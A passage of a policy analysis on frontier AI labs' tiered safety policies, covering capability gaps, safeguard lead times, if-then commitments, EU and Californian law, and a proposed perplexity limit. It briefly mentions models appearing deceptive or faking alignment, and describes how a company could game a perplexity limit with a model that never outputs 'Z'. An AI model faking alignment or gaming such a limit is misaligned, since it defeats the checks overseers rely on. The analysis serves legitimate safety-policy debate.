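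The time between tiers has varied too much to plan around, as the contrast between hacking and biology shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of AI abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which implies that risk prevention was falling behind.

Future gaps may also be shorter than past ones. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss has fallen seven times faster since about February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes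 that OpenAI admits its test dataset is small. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't necessarily mean that dangers will arrive seven times faster.

Companies rely most on the assumption that a model will pass easy tests before it gains a dangerous ability, because testing for the ability itself is slow, expensive or dangerous. As Karnofsky (2024) explains in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a model that can't answer questions about chemical and biological weapons is probably a long way from being able to guide an amateur through making one.

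Using an easy test to rule out a dangerous ability works only if the easy task is a prerequisite for the hard one. In the study of how abilities emerge during training, more than a quarter of the composite tasks emerged before at least one of their components. People are also poor at predicting which exam questions will be hard for models. A model's failure on an easy test is therefore decent evidence that it is safe, but weaker evidence than it seems.

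Karnofsky proposes to back up the easy tests with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within a year or so. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. This test costs far more to run than a set of questions, but it is close enough to the real danger to avoid guessing about the order in which abilities arrive. Karnofsky argues that if a model passed, the company should act as if the danger were real, because nobody would have a practical way of showing that the model couldn't cause harm, even if that were true.

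### When work on the next safeguards must begin

Suppose a company needs a new safeguard by the time its models reach Critical. If the safeguard takes longer to build than the models take to get from High to Critical, work has to start before any model reaches High. Otherwise, the company can wait after reaching High, but for no longer than the difference between the two times.

For hacking, the gap was about seven months, from February to September 2026:

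| Months needed to build the safeguard | Latest start | Date in the hacking case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months after High | June 2026 |
| 7 | When a model reaches High | February 2026 |
| 12 | 5 months before High | September 2025 |
| 20 | 13 months before High | January 2025 |

The last row uses the 20 months between September 2023, when Anthropic first described its level 3 safeguards, and May 2025, when it activated them. This figure is probably too high because Anthropic wasn't building them the whole time, though GovAI notes that Karnofsky has stressed how much effort they took. If a safeguard against Critical hacking took as long, OpenAI would have had to start in January 2025, when it still rated its models below Medium in hacking.

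A company that needed 12 months to prepare a safeguard, and waited for the High threshold before starting, would be five months late. It would then have to hold the model back for that long or go ahead without the safeguard. By comparison, OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 lasted two weeks.

An early warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then confirmed the rating 25 days later. That is enough time for a company to restrict access and extend its existing monitoring, but not to develop a safeguard that needs a year of research.

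Planners also don't know the gap in advance. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the gap could be 7 months, as in hacking, or 17, the time biology has already spent at High. If the company plans for the midpoint, it starts work when a model reaches High and finishes five months late if the gap is 7 months. If it plans for the 7-month gap, it starts five months before High, and the safeguard is ready at least ten months early if the gap turns out to be the longer one. Finishing early mostly wastes money and staff time, which is usually better than finishing late. The exception is when the same people could have been working on a danger that was arriving sooner, and avoiding that requires a forecast of the order in which the dangers will arrive.

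### Whether an if-then rule needs a forecast

Defenders of tiered policies can reply that the policies were never meant to predict the order in which abilities arrive. Karnofsky made this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model has ability X, and to delay the model if necessary. It can make separate promises about hacking, biology and AI research. Each takes effect when its own condition is met, so the company has a safeguard planned whichever danger comes first.

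People who disagree about timing can therefore support the same rule. Someone who expects the danger next year will expect to need costly safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come will expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky also argues that many dangers call for the same safeguards. Protecting a model from theft, for example, helps against terrorists, criminals and probably some threats nobody has thought of yet. This is the reply's strongest point, because a company can get such safeguards right even if it is completely wrong about the order in which abilities arrive.

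But choosing which rules to write still requires a forecast. Karnofsky calls an ability that triggers a rule a "tripwire", and one of his criteria is that it "might emerge relatively soon". He calls predicting this "a fraught exercise" and narrows the candidates in three ways. He mostly considers abilities that at least some people already have. He pictures AI working through a computer, as a remote employee would, and leaves out tasks that depend on physical presence. He also omits some dangers because another tripwire should give early warning of them. For instance, he uses automated AI research as the tripwire for automated research in other fields.

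All three choices are predictions about which abilities will come first. Leaving out physical tasks was sensible because robots have lagged far behind language models. Using AI research as a warning for other research is less clearly sensible. AI was proving major theorems in October 2026, before Anthropic or OpenAI had declared its threshold for AI research met, although mathematics isn't one of the dangerous fields Karnofsky had in mind.

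Companies and experts also change their minds about which abilities belong on the list, and a test result can't trigger a rule that a company doesn't have. Two of Karnofsky's six tripwires were about hacking and one was about persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked dangers four months later. According to GovAI, Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the references to cyber operations.

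The if-then approach needs a much smaller forecast than a staged roadmap. A company has to list the dangers that could arrive before it could build safeguards against them, but it doesn't have to rank them by when they will arrive. Moravec's four generations would have been useful as an unranked list of things to prepare for. Ranking matters when the company can't prepare for everything at once. Karnofsky accepts this when he suggests that a company estimate how many years remain before its models reach a tripwire, and assign staff to the safeguards accordingly. The number of years will differ from one danger to another.

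### Critics who doubt the promises

Other objections are about whether companies will keep their rules. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines promises that someone might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned with human aims. It argues that models have now met all of these conditions or come close, so companies should pause until they know what safeguards are needed. The promises benefit from hindsight, since their author knew which conditions models would meet. Still, it is fair to ask whether a company in 2020 would have expected to carry on after its models met them.

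A strict rule can also make a company reluctant to admit that a model has met the condition. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0, because the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold when crossing it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay critical of the policy change, reports that Karnofsky now considers making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A commenter on Karnofsky's post about the policy found this hard to reconcile with his 2024 paper. Another commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

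Karnofsky's views haven't changed quite as much as this suggests. In 2024 he wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and suggested an escape clause for a company about to be overtaken by a less careful rival. He also warned that if-then commitments might not be mature enough to contain extremely dangerous abilities if these arrived within a few years. He expected formal standards, and then regulation based on them, to become possible after about two years, by which time OpenAI had a model at the Critical level.

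### How much history carries over

Predicting the order in which abilities arrive is probably easier for companies writing safety policies than the history of roadmaps suggests. Moravec forecast 40 years ahead and the 2016 survey covered up to 50, while a company setting its next tier forecasts only one or two model generations ahead and can test the current model first. Holson, who had similar advantages, put his household tasks in roughly the right order.

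The abilities in safety policies are also more alike than those in the 2016 survey, where five milestones in games and robotics accounted for more than half of the inversions up to early 2023. Hacking and AI research both take place on a computer, so they differ less than writing essays and doing laundry do. Biology is the partial exception, because someone has to do the laboratory work.

On the other hand, timing errors are more serious over a short horizon. An error of six months hardly matters on a roadmap that runs from 2010 to 2040, but it is almost as long as the gap between OpenAI's two hacking tiers. Robots finished nearly all of Holson's tasks far sooner than he expected. A safety team that made the same mistake would have planned the right safeguards but would not have time to build them.

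Knowing how fast models are improving overall isn't enough to predict when they will gain a particular dangerous ability. When OpenAI published its loss curve, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on it. Some people did predict parts of the order, such as coding before research, but that doesn't mean anyone can predict how low the loss must be before a model can break into a hardened network.

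### What the remedies cost

Companies, critics and lawmakers have proposed several ways to make tiers depend less on order.

| Remedy | Assumption it removes or weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each danger | Removes the need for dangers to arrive together | More tests, and dangerous combinations can slip through |
| Margins below each threshold | Weakens the need for a long gap between tiers | Safeguards on models that may not need them |
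| Regular review of the whole list | Removes none, but shortens the life of a mistake | Repeated chances to loosen the rules |
| Safety cases instead of fixed levels | Removes the need for higher tiers to contain lower ones | Heavy reliance on judgement |
| A shared limit on general ability | Removes the need for dangers to arrive together or for easy tests to come first | Slows harmless progress, and may miss some dangers |

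OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use separate thresholds for each ability, and the evidence for doing so is strong. But separate thresholds can miss harms that require several abilities at once. A model just below the thresholds for both hacking and autonomy would trigger neither, but it could be more dangerous than a model that has crossed only one.

A margin like the one below Google DeepMind's critical levels is useful only if it lasts at least as long as the work still to be done, but companies have measured margins in computing power or test scores instead of months. If a company had set its margin as a 0.026 drop in pretraining loss, the margin would last about 14 months at the 2022–2025 rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate, but about two months at the rate since February 2026.

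Regular review suits a young field. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for releasing risk policies early and improving them, as companies do with products. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. If tiers arrive seven months apart, as they did in hacking, that schedule would allow one or two reviews between them, while a yearly schedule might allow none. However, a company can also use a review to remove a threshold it is about to cross, and some critics suspect Anthropic of doing this.

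A safety case doesn't need a ladder of levels, because the company has to argue that a particular model is safe in a particular use. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover mainly objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under strong pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks that blocking only dangerous releases may stop companies too late, because thieves could steal a model, or the method for making it, before its release.

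OpenAI's plan to require safety cases for large training runs addresses part of this problem, because the review comes before the model exists. But the judgement is harder, because the company has to argue about abilities it can't test yet. Westover would prefer immediate legal limits, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions, but it would restrict safe models as much as dangerous ones.

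### Tiers in European and Californian law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the safety chapter have to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier it hasn't reached, and outline the safeguards each tier would need.

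The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they have to explain their assumptions. The Code therefore makes the forecast hidden in a tiered policy explicit. A regulator could compare the estimate with the time needed to build the next safeguards and ask why work on them hasn't started. Companies can still draw their tiers in different places because the Code doesn't set them. They also don't have to publish their estimates in full, which will make it hard for outsiders to score the estimates for accuracy.

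California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires less. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and review it at least once a year. They also have to regularly send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require developers to predict when models will reach them. It mainly makes each company's rules public, so others can notice when the company changes them.

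Laws can also require a company to cover dangers that it left off its own list. OpenAI covers manipulation and loss of control in the framework it wrote for these laws, though its own High and Critical tiers include neither as a separate category. GovAI reports that Anthropic also has a separate framework for its legal obligations. A company can thus end up with two lists of dangers and be free to shorten only its own.

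### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested setting thresholds on models' general capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a common measure. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

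Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

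With a general limit, nobody has to guess whether hacking or biology will become dangerous first. If all models stay below a certain level of ability, none of the dangers above that level arrive. But a limit based on perplexity works only if perplexity tracks danger, and often it doesn't. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

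OpenAI's own danger ratings show the same problem. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology during that period, so a perplexity limit would probably have given no warning. Pretraining began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3, the generation that reached High in hacking. Perplexity may track skill in hacking more closely than skill in biology because OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase.

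In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company by publishing its loss curve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that a complete system would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a measure. As Lorica summarises the argument, companies facing a limit on pretraining would push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then improve their models very quickly once the limit was lifted.

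Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would treat any text containing a Z as impossible. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and his co-authors also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

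They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because they think even a flawed limit would slow progress and could be improved later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused training methods. A general limit could allow more time to build safeguards, but companies would still need separate tests for hacking, biology and AI research to know which safeguards to build first.
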